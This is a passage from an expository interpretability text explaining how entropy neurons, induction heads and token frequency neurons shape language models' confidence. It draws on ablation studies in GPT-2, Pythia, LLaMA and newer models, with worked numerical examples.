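In the three-token example from the previous section, suppose that with the neuron at its average activation, the null part of the stream is 1 and the logits are 6, 4 and 2. On this token the neuron is more active than usual and adds another 3 in the null direction, so the model's actual probabilities are 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. If the top token is correct, the loss is 0.31. Ablation restores the logits to 6, 4 and 2 and lowers the loss to 0.14, so the total effect is 0.17. With the scale frozen, ablation changes nothing because the unembedding matrix maps the neuron's output to zero, so the direct effect is 0 and the ratio is 1. A neuron that raises the logit of one token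 and barely changes the scale would have nearly equal total and direct effects, and a ratio near 0.

The ratio can be negative, so it can't always be read as a percentage of the total effect. If a neuron's direct effect raises the loss on a token by 0.10 and the change in scale lowers it by 0.04, the total effect is 0.06 and the ratio is −0.04/0.06, or about −0.67. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a neuron with a negligible total effect can have a ratio of 1.

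Stolfo and colleagues wanted to pick out neurons with little direct effect. They decided against the more obvious measure, the effect through the scale alone, because it would also be large for a neuron with a long vector that boosts one particular token.

The test on GPT-2 Small compared the six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons, using 100 sequences of 256 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

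Part of this result follows from arithmetic, since the ratio must be 1 for a last-layer neuron that writes only into an exact null space. But the experiment also shows, as the weights alone could not, that the neurons' ordinary variation on real text measurably affects the loss, and that GPT-2 Small's null space is close enough to exact for the scale to account for most of that effect. The effect on the loss would not be expected if the neurons acted as a constant bias, as Katz and Belinkov describe, because mean ablation leaves a constant contribution in place.

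The comparison with random neurons leaves some doubt about whether the direction or the length of a neuron's output weight vector makes the difference. Stolfo and colleagues' analysis of each neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small helps resolve this doubt. The neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest mediated fractions, and the six entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to directions in the null space.

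LLaMA2 7B has a similar group of neurons. In a separate test on 4,000 tokens, mean-ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the model's top token, as expected if they act like a temperature.

### Differences between model families

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis in seven models from five families, taking roughly the bottom 1% of singular directions as the null space. They used less text for the larger models: 12,800 tokens for GPT-2 Medium and Phi-2, and 7,680 for LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B. Every model had some last-layer neurons that wrote mainly into the null space, but the share of those neurons' effect that went through the scale varied widely.

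| Model | Parameters | Final normalization | Effect through the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | LayerNorm | about 80% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | LayerNorm | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 7 billion | RMSNorm | about 80% |
| Pythia | 410 million and 1 billion | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | RMSNorm | 30–40% |

The mechanism's importance varies by model. In Pythia and Gemma, 60% to 70% of the neurons' effect on the loss remains when the scale can't change, so these neurons act mostly on the logits directly. That direct effect might still alter confidence, for instance by moving probability between the leading token and all the others, but a change in loss doesn't show whether it does.

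It seems fair to say that neurons writing into the least influential directions are common to all the models tested. The stronger claim, that such neurons work mainly as a temperature, has good support in GPT-2, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B and fails in the other two families. (The title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper uses "universal" in a narrower sense, for neurons that respond to the same inputs in copies of a model with different starting weights. Only 1% to 5% of neurons met that standard.)

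Nobody has explained the split. Neither the type of normalization nor model size accounts for it. LayerNorm and RMSNorm each appear in both groups, and GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in the table, has one of the highest figures. Stolfo and colleagues suspect it comes from differences in architecture and training settings, possibly including dropout.

This pattern would appear if the directions treated as the null space still affected the logits. Xu's Pythia models lack the sharp drop in singular values that GPT-2 Small has, so their bottom 1% of directions is the low end of a continuous range. A neuron can have a $\rho$ close to 1 there and still change the logits directly, which lowers the mediated fraction. Plotting that fraction against the singular values of the directions each neuron uses would be an easy way to check this.

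### Tests in newer open-weight models

The newest model in that comparison, Gemma 2B, came out in early 2024. No published test appears to have frozen the normalization scale for individual neurons in Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma 3 or gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. In the closest study, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues froze the scale in Gemma 2 2B but tested residual-stream directions learned by a sparse autoencoder rather than individual neurons.

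Work on newer models has mostly searched for candidate entropy neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) measured norms and LogitVar in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, among other models. Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons by LogitVar and $\rho$ in five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They set no numerical threshold and picked the fewest neurons that stood out clearly on both measures. This gave 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 and about 10 in Llama-3-8B, or 0.7 per thousand neurons in its last layer. They also ablated these neurons, but scored the results by whether the model's answer came from the prompt or from its training, which doesn't show how the neurons produced the change.

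The most direct evidence on confidence in newer models comes from Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, a study of uncertainty in models that answer from supplied documents. They ranked the last-layer neurons by LogitVar alone and mean-ablated the 30 lowest while three instruction-tuned models answered questions about a passage. Entropy fell consistently, whereas ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating the lowest 10, 20 or 30 neurons gave similar trends.

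This is good evidence that low-LogitVar neurons in at least one Llama 3 model raise entropy on ordinary tasks, but weaker evidence that they do so through the temperature mechanism. Entropy can fall for other reasons, such as a direct boost to the leading token, and Kuleshova and colleagues didn't measure how much of the drop remains when the scale is frozen. They also selected 30 neurons, three times as many as Tighidet and colleagues selected in the closely related Llama-3-8B, so the larger set may well include neurons that the stricter criteria would exclude.

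Xu's results suggest that the mediated fraction may be lower in Llama 3 than in LLaMA2 7B. Xu found no near-zero singular values in Llama-3.1-8B, much as in Pythia, while two Qwen3 models had a few. If the emptiness of the null space determines how these neurons act, Llama 3.1 should look more like Pythia, and the Qwen3 models should have some directions well suited to the mechanism. This is a guess from the weights, and a neuron in Qwen3 would still have to use those directions.

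The test takes little compute. Because the neurons are in the last MLP, a researcher can run the model once, save the final residual streams and activations, and redo only the normalization and unembedding for each neuron. Stolfo and colleagues' longest run took about 12 hours on a single GPU. The test would need some adaptation for the gpt-oss models, which route each token to a few of many small MLPs. A neuron's average activation then depends on whether the tokens that bypass it count as zeros. Dense models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B don't have this problem.

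## When entropy neurons fire and what they change

An average over thousands of tokens can show that a neuron affects the loss, but it doesn't show which predictions the neuron affects. Stolfo and colleagues therefore followed one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, neuron 11.2378, token by token on web text. (The name means neuron 2,378 in layer 11, the model's last layer.)

### Hedging on single tokens

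The experiment used a one-sided form of mean ablation called clipping, which reset the neuron's activation to its average whenever it rose above that average and left lower activations unchanged. Any change in the output therefore comes from the neuron's above-average activations.

Clipping lowered the loss slightly where GPT-2 had confidently predicted the correct token, and raised it, sometimes sharply, where GPT-2 had confidently predicted a wrong one. In one example, from a web page about "Skin Peeling and Mes...", the model strongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", which would complete the name of a cosmetic treatment. The page seems to have misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy", which splits into different tokens, so a sensible prediction was wrong. The neuron was active at that point and kept the loss from rising as high as it otherwise would have.

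Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging. It slightly raises the loss when the leading token is correct and greatly lowers it when that token is wrong. If a model gives its leading token a probability of 0.999 and the only alternative 0.001, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the 0.999 to about 0.990. This raises the loss by about 0.009 nats if the leading token is correct and lowers it by about 2.3 if the alternative is correct. The change therefore reduces the average loss only if the leading token is wrong more than about once in 260 predictions. If it is wrong only once in 1,000, as the original probability implied, the average loss rises. Hedging thus lowers the average loss only where the predictions would otherwise be overconfident.

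The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, neuron 31.3228, showed the same pattern. Clipping it significantly lowered the entropy, which reduced the loss on correct predictions and increased it on incorrect ones.

This pattern is limited evidence of calibration, because any component that raises entropy would produce it, as would raising the temperature. A neuron that improves calibration would be more active when a confident prediction is likely to be wrong than when an equally confident prediction is likely to be right. The token-by-token results don't include that comparison.

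The net effect on the loss also seems to be small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium together lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. This is partly because small decreases in loss on correct predictions offset large increases on wrong ones. Also, when a model's temperature is already close to the best value, a small change in either direction barely affects the average loss. The 0.1% change is therefore consistent with the neurons setting the temperature about right, but also with their not mattering much.

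### Repeated text

A better test of when entropy neurons fire would use text where overconfidence is predictable, and repetition is a good candidate. Names, titles and stock phrases often recur in ordinary text, and once a phrase has started to repeat, the next token is usually easy to guess. But the guess can be badly wrong at the point where the repetition ends.

Induction heads help models continue repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines them as attention heads that, when a random sequence of tokens repeats, attend to the token that followed the current token last time and raise that token's logit. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads promote "sat on the mat".

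In small models, this takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it. In "cat sat", for example, the position of "sat" then also carries the information that "cat" came before it. When "cat" appears again, the second head attends to the position with that information and copies "sat" forward as the prediction. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Larger models have more complicated versions, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says the core principle stays the same.

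To see how entropy neurons respond to repeated text, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages from C4, each twice in a row. Loss and entropy both fell sharply on the second copy, as expected if the model recognizes the repeat. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Entropy neurons had some of the largest changes in the last layer, both in GPT-2 Small and in LLaMA2 7B.

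The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation during the second copy to its average from the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model much less confident than it would otherwise have been. The other neurons had much smaller effects. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 raised the entropy slightly, so their extra activity had made the predictions a little sharper. The temperature mechanism allows this because a push along a null direction can shorten the residual stream as well as lengthen it.

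The 70% figure is the largest reduction at any position, and it applies to an entropy that was already low. With two candidate tokens, raising the probability of the leading one by less than a percentage point, from 0.99 to 0.999, cuts the entropy by 86%, from 0.056 to 0.008 nats. The duplicated passages also can't show that hedging helps, because the second copy never departs from the first. Copying is therefore always correct, and a flatter prediction mostly adds to the loss.

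Repeated phrases in natural text are a better guide to everyday use than the artificial test. Stolfo and colleagues selected 1,000 C4 sequences in which a six-token phrase occurs twice, excluding phrases that repeat a token. The neurons' activations changed less than in the artificial test. Clipping neuron 11.2378, still the most influential of the six neurons, lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

### From induction heads to entropy neurons

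Stolfo and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the neuron's response or just happen to be active on the same text. A head with nothing to copy usually attends to the first token, the attention sink described earlier. They therefore switched off an induction head by forcing it to attend only to that token, and recorded what happened to the entropy neurons.

Head 1 in layer 5 (L5H1) had the largest effect. Switching it off lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 on the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the two next strongest induction heads alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the neuron's activation close to its level on the first copy. For comparison, the researchers switched off heads from layers 5 and 6 that also tend to attend to the first token but don't match repeats, and this had little effect. This is good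 causal evidence that the neuron's response to repetition depends on induction heads, at least in GPT-2 Small.

L5H1 could influence neuron 11.2378 through the part of its output that depends on which token it is copying, or through a part that may be the same whenever it copies anything and could act as a general signal that text is repeating. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average over the second copies, which keeps the common part and removes most of the information about particular tokens. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, whereas switching the head off lowered it by about 5. Roughly four-fifths of the head's influence on this neuron therefore seems to come from the common part.

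The induction signal isn't enough by itself, though. When Stolfo and colleagues inserted the same average output during the first copy, before anything had repeated, the activations hardly rose. They speculate that later components combine the induction signal with a second one, from heads that detect duplicate tokens, and activate the entropy neurons only when both are present.

Their last analysis also suggests that the induction heads act on the neurons through intermediate components. They measured each earlier component's direct contribution to a neuron's activation by multiplying the component's output by the neuron's input weights. They then compared repeated passages with versions whose first half came from a different text. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was not especially strong. Often it lowered the activation, although the heads' overall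 effect was to raise it. Much of the direct contribution came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and from one attention head in layer 11. It is unknown how those components turn the induction heads' output into a push in the opposite direction to the heads' direct effect.

Neuron 11.2870 is the exception. It is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repeat, where it raises the entropy. This timing makes sense because a second "Mr." in a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" could easily be followed by another name, while a copy is much more likely after twenty matching tokens. The same head, L5H1, boosts 11.2870 at the start of a repeat and suppresses it afterwards. Earlier work found that L5H1 specializes in long repeats, which may be how it can supply information about how far a repeat has progressed.

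The contrast between neurons 11.2378 and 11.2870 is probably the best evidence in this study that the confidence adjustment depends on context, since a fixed temperature couldn't produce that contrast. But the experiments don't measure how often copying fails at each stage of a repeat, so they can't show whether the model lowers its confidence by the right amount.

Entropy neurons are one of several influences on copying. Some token frequency neurons and some attention heads also respond to repetition, and other neurons encourage it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier studies that identified "repetition neurons" and substantially reduced repetitive output by deactivating them. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language models trained on protein sequences,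 induction heads drive the completion of repeats while repetition-sensitive neurons in the middle layers inhibit it. The division of labour is similar, but the mechanism is probably different, because a neuron in the middle of a network can act through many later layers.

### Prompts that contradict what the model learned

If entropy neurons limit a model's confidence when it copies, removing them might make it copy more. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that state something false and then have the model complete the same claim, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The repeated wording makes induction heads likely to predict "Italy", while the model's training favours "France".

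The prompts follow the method in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked each model for thousands of simple facts and recorded its answers, true or not. They then replaced each answer with the three others of the same type to which the model gave the lowest probability. This produced about 10,000 prompts that contradicted the model's answers. The model completed each prompt with up to 10 tokens, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

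An answer counts as copied if it matches the false statement, as learned if it matches the model's original answer, and as undefined if it matches neither. Most answers were copied. An undefined answer can still make sense. For example, after reading that Harney County has its capital in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B answered "Burns", which counts as undefined because the model's original answer was "Oregon".

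Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons by LogitVar and $\rho$ alone. The neurons they selected in Llama-3-8B have shorter output vectors than others in the same layer, and a neuron with a short output vector can change the normalization scale noticeably only if its activation is large. Llama's gated activations allow that, but they didn't measure the scale, so it's less certain that these neurons work like the ones in GPT-2.

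The researchers replaced the activations of all the selected neurons in a model at once with their averages over the contradictory prompts themselves, then did the same with 100 random sets of neurons of equal size. Every contradictory prompt contains a repeat, so the averages probably preserved some of the neurons' usual response to repetition, which would make this a fairly mild intervention.

| Model | Answers that changed category | Percentile among random sets | Undefined answers that became copies (random sets) | Learned answers that became copies (random sets) |
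|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

In four of the five models, ablating entropy neurons turned undefined answers into copies more often than random ablation did. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, and they give examples from Phi-1.5 in which ablation replaced the learned answer with the false one. In one, the model named Google instead of Apple as the company behind Mac OS X Panther.

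In the table, ablating entropy neurons turned learned answers into copies more often than random ablation did only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B, and less often in the other three models. In Llama-3-8B, it also turned 3.1% of undefined answers into learned ones, compared with 0.1% for random sets. Undefined answers in that model therefore changed in both directions, becoming copies about twice as often as they became learned answers. Mistral-7B showed the reverse of the pattern in most of the other models, and none of its undefined answers became copies.

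The overall effects are tiny. In every model, at least 99% of answers stayed in the same category, and with 10,000 prompts, the 0.1% in Pythia would be about 10 answers. The choice between copying and recalling seems to depend mostly on earlier layers. In the 2024 study, a simple classifier could predict which source Pythia-1.4B would use, based on its layer 15 activations, with up to 87% accuracy. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the last layer makes small corrections to a choice that is already mostly made.

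### Why greedy answers changed at all

Even these small effects are puzzling if entropy neurons act as a temperature. Changing the temperature preserves the ranking of the tokens, so greedy decoding picks the same first token. The second prediction then starts from identical text, so its top token is also unchanged, and the same holds for every later token in the answer. A pure temperature change should therefore have given exactly 0% in every column of the table.

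The most likely explanation is that the neurons also write outside the null space. Xu's results for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B make this especially plausible for Llama-3-8B. Tighidet and colleagues counted 96 directions as the null space in Llama-3-8B. A neuron could lie almost entirely within those 96 directions and still shift the leading candidates relative to each other.

When the researchers fixed the neurons at three standard deviations above their averages, or at the highest observed value if that was lower, 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers changed category. The same treatment changed 7.8% of answers in GPT-2 Small and 1.0% in Phi-1.5. Llama's RMSNorm has no learned offset, so in exact arithmetic a change of scale can't alter its greedy answers. The neurons must therefore be able to move the logits directly, though values this extreme are weak evidence of how much they do so in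 normal use.

Removing several neurons together can enlarge the effect but can't create it. If a dozen neurons each shift the gap between two tokens by 0.02, the total could reach 0.24 if the shifts all have the same sign, or about 0.07 if their signs are random. But if each neuron wrote only into an exact null space, the sum of their outputs would lie there too, and removing all twelve would still be a pure temperature change. The random control sets contained the same number of neurons, so the number removed doesn't by itself explain why the results differed from the controls.

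Near ties may help explain which answers changed. A direct shift of 0.1 can reverse the order of two tokens only if their logits are less than 0.1 apart, and undefined answers may often be cases in which no candidate had a clear lead. Undefined answers were the least stable kind in three of the five models. Ablation changed about 9% of them in Llama-3-8B, against 1% or less of the copied and learned answers. In Phi-1.5 the figures were 3.6% and 0.5%. In GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B, however, learned answers changed more often than undefined ones (6.2% against 3.6% in GPT-2 Small), so near ties among undefined answers can't fully explain the changes. The explanation also depends on some direct effect, because a pure temperature change is no more likely to reverse a near tie than a wide gap. An easy test would be to record the gap between the top two logits before ablation and check whether the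 changed answers cluster at small gaps.

A change of scale could still reorder tokens in two ways. One is through the learned offset in LayerNorm, which GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-1.5 use. LayerNorm adds the offset after dividing by the scale, so a larger scale shrinks the part of the logits that depends on the text but not the fixed part. Suppose two tokens have text-dependent logits of 5.0 and 4.8, and the offset adds 0 to the first and 0.15 to the second. The first token leads by 5.0 to 4.95. If the scale grows by half, the text-dependent parts shrink to 3.33 and 3.20, and the second token leads by 3.35 to 3.33. This can't explain the results in Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, which use RMSNorm and so have no offset.

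The other possible cause is rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two close logits can round to the same number, and rescaling the logits can change which ones do. This might produce a few of the changes if the models ran in such a format, but it doesn't obviously explain why undefined answers would move toward the copy.

So the conflict study mostly measures a side effect of these neurons, the part of their output that reaches the logits directly. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, this follows from the architecture, apart from rounding. For the three LayerNorm models, separating the direct effect from the offset's effect would require an ablation with the scale frozen.

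Greedy decoding also hides the effect we would expect a temperature to have on copying. Suppose an entropy neuron lowers the probability of a copied word from 0.87 to 0.73, as in the worked example with logits of 6, 4 and 2. Greedy decoding picks the same word either way, but sampling would produce the copy about 14 fewer times in 100. Comparing the copied word's probability before and after ablation would capture this effect and would not require new prompts.

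## Components that pull predictions toward token frequency

Raising the temperature pushes a prediction toward the uniform distribution, in which a rare token is as likely as a comma. When the context gives little information about the next token, a better prediction gives each token a probability close to its frequency in text. Some late components move the output toward or away from these frequencies. This changes the model's confidence, but unlike a change in temperature, it can also change which token ranks first.

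### Why frequency is a good fallback

Suppose a predictor has to give the same distribution $q$ at every position. If token $t$ makes up a fraction $p_t$ of the text, the average loss is

$$-\sum_t p_t \ln q_t = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best constant prediction is the frequency distribution. If three tokens make up 67%, 24% and 9% of a text, predicting those frequencies gives an average loss of 0.83 nats per token. Predicting one-third for each gives 1.10, and the difference of 0.27 is the KL divergence.

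Neural networks learn to predict token frequencies early in training. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) found that after a few hundred training updates, translation models output roughly the frequency distribution of tokens, whatever the context. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes this as the first of several phases, with models fitting the statistics of longer and longer token sequences before they learn more abstract patterns.

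Stolfo and colleagues looked for signs of the same fallback in a fully trained model, Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. Over 10,000 tokens, when output entropy was higher, $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{freq}}\,\|\,P_{\text{model}})$ tended to be smaller, where $P_{\text{freq}}$ is the token frequency distribution of the training text. So the model's predictions tended to be closer to overall token frequencies when it was less confident.

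Some of this correlation is unavoidable. A confident prediction gives nearly every other token a tiny probability, common ones included, which makes the divergence large. Raising the temperature would usually reduce the divergence too, even though it moves the prediction toward the uniform distribution. The correlation is therefore compatible with a frequency fallback but isn't strong evidence for one.

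### How to find a token frequency neuron

Stolfo and colleagues then searched the last layer for neurons that act on frequency directly. The method compares total and direct effects, as in their test for entropy neurons, but it holds one direction of the logits fixed instead of the normalization scale:

1. Take the logarithm of every token's frequency and subtract the average over the vocabulary. The result is the frequency direction, $v_{\text{freq}}$, with positive entries for common tokens and negative entries for rare ones.
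2. Mean-ablate a neuron, which changes the logits from $l$ to $l^{-i}$, and measure the total effect on the loss.
3. Restore the logits' original component along the frequency direction, and measure the direct effect:

$$\tilde{l}^{-i} = l^{-i} + \frac{l\cdot v_{\text{freq}} - l^{-i}\cdot v_{\text{freq}}}{\lVert v_{\text{freq}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{freq}}$$

One minus the ratio of the direct to the total effect is now the fraction that depends on the frequency direction.

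Suppose a common, a mid-frequency and a rare token have entries of 1, 0 and −1 in $v_{\text{freq}}$. The model gives them logits of 3, 2 and 1, and ablating a neuron changes these to 3.5, 1.7 and 0.5. The ablation increases the component along $v_{\text{freq}}$, and step 3 removes this increase by subtracting 0.5 from the first logit and adding 0.5 to the third. The logits are then 3, 1.7 and 1, so only the change to the mid-frequency token remains. If the common token is correct, the total effect is 0.213 nats and the direct effect is 0.066 nats, so the ratio is 1 − 0.066/0.213 = 0.69.

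Pythia 410M has neurons whose effect on the loss depends substantially on the frequency direction. Ablating them also changes the divergence from $P_{\text{freq}}$ considerably, about as much as ablating some entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues named them token frequency neurons. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, the fraction of a neuron's effect mediated by the frequency direction reaches about 0.6 in the clearest examples. Both models also have neurons for which this fraction is clearly negative, meaning that their effect through the frequency direction partly cancels the rest of their effect.

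The relative effects of frequency neurons and entropy neurons vary by model. In Pythia 1B, both change the divergence from $P_{\text{freq}}$ by similar amounts. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons change it much more, so they probably matter more there. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so the researchers estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of a public imitation of that text. This difference between the models fits the earlier finding that null-space neurons work mostly through the scale in GPT-2 Small and much less so in Pythia, though three models are too few to establish a trade-off.

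The test doesn't completely separate the two mechanisms, because step 2 lets the normalization scale change. Changing the scale multiplies all the logits, including their component along $v_{\text{freq}}$. The test can therefore count part of an entropy neuron's effect as a frequency effect even if the neuron only changed the temperature.

A push along the frequency direction can change the ranking of tokens. Adding $\delta v_{\text{freq}}$ to the logits raises token $i$'s logit relative to token $j$'s by $\delta \ln(f_i/f_j)$, where $f$ is a token's frequency. If one token is 100 times as common as another and $\delta$ is 0.1, the common token gains 0.46 relative to the rare one, which is enough to overtake it if the rare token led by 0.4. A frequency neuron can therefore change a model's accuracy and greedy output as well as its confidence.

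### A neuron with an unexpected sign

Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M raises the entropy and brings the output closer to $P_{\text{freq}}$ when it is more active. Its output vector has a negative projection on the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, although one would expect a neuron with this effect to promote common tokens.

This makes sense if the prediction already favours common tokens too strongly. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to the three tokens that make up 67%, 24% and 9% of a text. Lowering the common token's logit by 1 and raising the rare one's by 1 changes the prediction to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which matches the tokens' frequencies. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats, and the divergence falls from 0.16 to zero. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model is, on average, biased toward predicting common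 tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

The words "on average" may be too strong. If $P_\delta$ is the prediction after adding $\delta v_{\text{freq}}$ to the logits, differentiating the divergence gives

$$\frac{d}{d\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{freq}}\,\|\,P_\delta)\Big|_{\delta=0} = \sum_t \bigl(P_{\text{model}}(t) - P_{\text{freq}}(t)\bigr)\,v_{\text{freq}}(t)$$

Suppressing common tokens reduces the divergence only where this sum is positive, meaning the prediction favors common tokens more than text as a whole does. If a model's predictions average out to the true frequencies, the sum averages to zero over all positions, but it can still be positive at the positions where a particular neuron matters. The published plot for neuron 23.417 covers only positions where the model's top token was correct, and correct guesses are probably mostly common tokens. The neuron's sign could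 therefore come from the choice of positions rather than from a general bias in the model.

Repeated text gives some support to this reading. Stolfo and colleagues fed Pythia 410M passages that occurred twice in a row. Neuron 23.417 became more active on the second copy, and clipping it there raised the entropy, so its extra activity had been making the model more confident, the reverse of its effect in the plot. A copied passage contains many rare tokens that the model can predict with near certainty, and suppressing common tokens sharpens those predictions. The neuron may push the logits the same way in both settings, while its effect on confidence depends on what the model was about to predict.

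Even a perfectly calibrated model could rank common tokens first disproportionately often, so this pattern doesn't establish a bias toward them. If "the" has a probability of 0.3 at each of 100 positions and no other token exceeds 0.1, "the" ranks first 100 times but should occur only 30 times. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports the pattern in eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It compared how often each model ranked a token first with how often that token occurs in text, and found slopes between 1.22 and 1.35 on logarithmic axes.

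### The frequency direction in the unembedding matrix

A component can push the logits along $v_{\text{freq}}$, which has one entry per vocabulary token, only if some direction in the residual stream produces roughly $v_{\text{freq}}$ in the logits. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found such a direction in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. Using only the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and token counts, they solved a least-squares problem for the vector $d$ that makes $W_U d$ best match the log token frequencies. In Pythia, the fit is poor before training and becomes good within a few thousand steps.

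They then split the normalized residual stream $y$ at each position into a part along $d$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$y = \lambda d + y_{\text{context}}, \qquad P_{\text{model}}(t) \propto P_{\text{freq}}(t)^{\lambda}\;e^{(W_U\,y_{\text{context}})_t}$$

$\lambda$ is an exponent on the frequency distribution. The frequencies have their full effect when $\lambda$ is 1 and no effect when it is 0, and the term favours rare tokens when $\lambda$ is negative. In 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ started high, fell quickly as the context grew, then levelled off. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens of each passage, and it jumped back up where they spliced one article onto another. These results are better evidence for a frequency fallback than the correlation in Pythia 410M is, because a loss of confidence alone wouldn't raise $\lambda$. $\lambda$ generally levelled off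 at a lower value in larger models, and it became slightly negative in Llama-3.1-70B.

Reducing $\lambda$ during generation improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Amplifying it, or making changes of the same size in random directions, made the results worse.

Liu, Arora and colleagues argue that token frequency neurons are surface manifestations of this direction, because any component changes the model's reliance on frequency to exactly the extent that it writes along $d$. This reason is true by definition if "reliance on frequency" means $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ doesn't capture everything about frequency in the logits. The part $y_{\text{context}}$ is at right angles to $d$ in the residual stream, but the unembedding matrix doesn't preserve right angles, so the logits it produces can still be correlated with frequency. A neuron could therefore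 pass the test of Stolfo and colleagues, which works on the logits, while writing little along $d$.

### The constant part of the logits

Models with LayerNorm can also store token frequencies in the final normalization's learned offset $\beta$ (also called a bias). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested this in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) by deleting the offset from GPT-2 and from BERT, a model that fills in masked words. They averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 texts and compared the averages with the word frequencies of the training corpus.

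| Model | KL divergence with the offset | Without it | Rank correlation between offset and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Removing the offset made common words less probable and rare words more probable. The last column shows how closely the offset's contribution to each token's logit tracks that token's frequency. The effect on predictions is large in GPT-2 Small but slight in the two biggest models, so they must store most of their frequency information elsewhere. Deleting the offset also raises their loss much less, by 0.06 nats in GPT-2 XL compared with about 1.2 in GPT-2 Small.

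The previous section noted that this offset lets a change of scale reorder tokens. It also determines where a larger scale pulls the output. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) writes GPT-2's logits as a part that depends on the text plus a constant for each token. The rest is a derivation from that formula, not an experimental result. Let $a$ be the text-dependent part at the current scale and $c = W_U\beta$ the constant part, so that $z = a + c$. If the scale grows by a factor $T$, only $a$ shrinks:

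$$z(T) = \frac{a}{T} + c = \frac{1}{T}\,z + \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{T}\Bigr)c$$

The new logits are a weighted average of the old logits and the constant part. As $T$ grows, the prediction approaches $\mathrm{softmax}(c)$, which is uniform only if the offset treats all tokens alike. To the extent that $c$ follows the logarithms of the token frequencies, a larger scale moves the output toward those frequencies. Tokens $i$ and $j$ swap places at

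$$T = \frac{a_i - a_j}{c_j - c_i}$$

provided this is greater than 1. In the next table, a common, a middling and a rare token have text-dependent logits of 1, 2.5 and 6, and the offset adds 1, 0 and −1.

| Growth in scale | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2.5, 5 | 0.04, 0.07, 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.5, 1.25, 2 | 0.29, 0.23, 0.48 | 1.05 |
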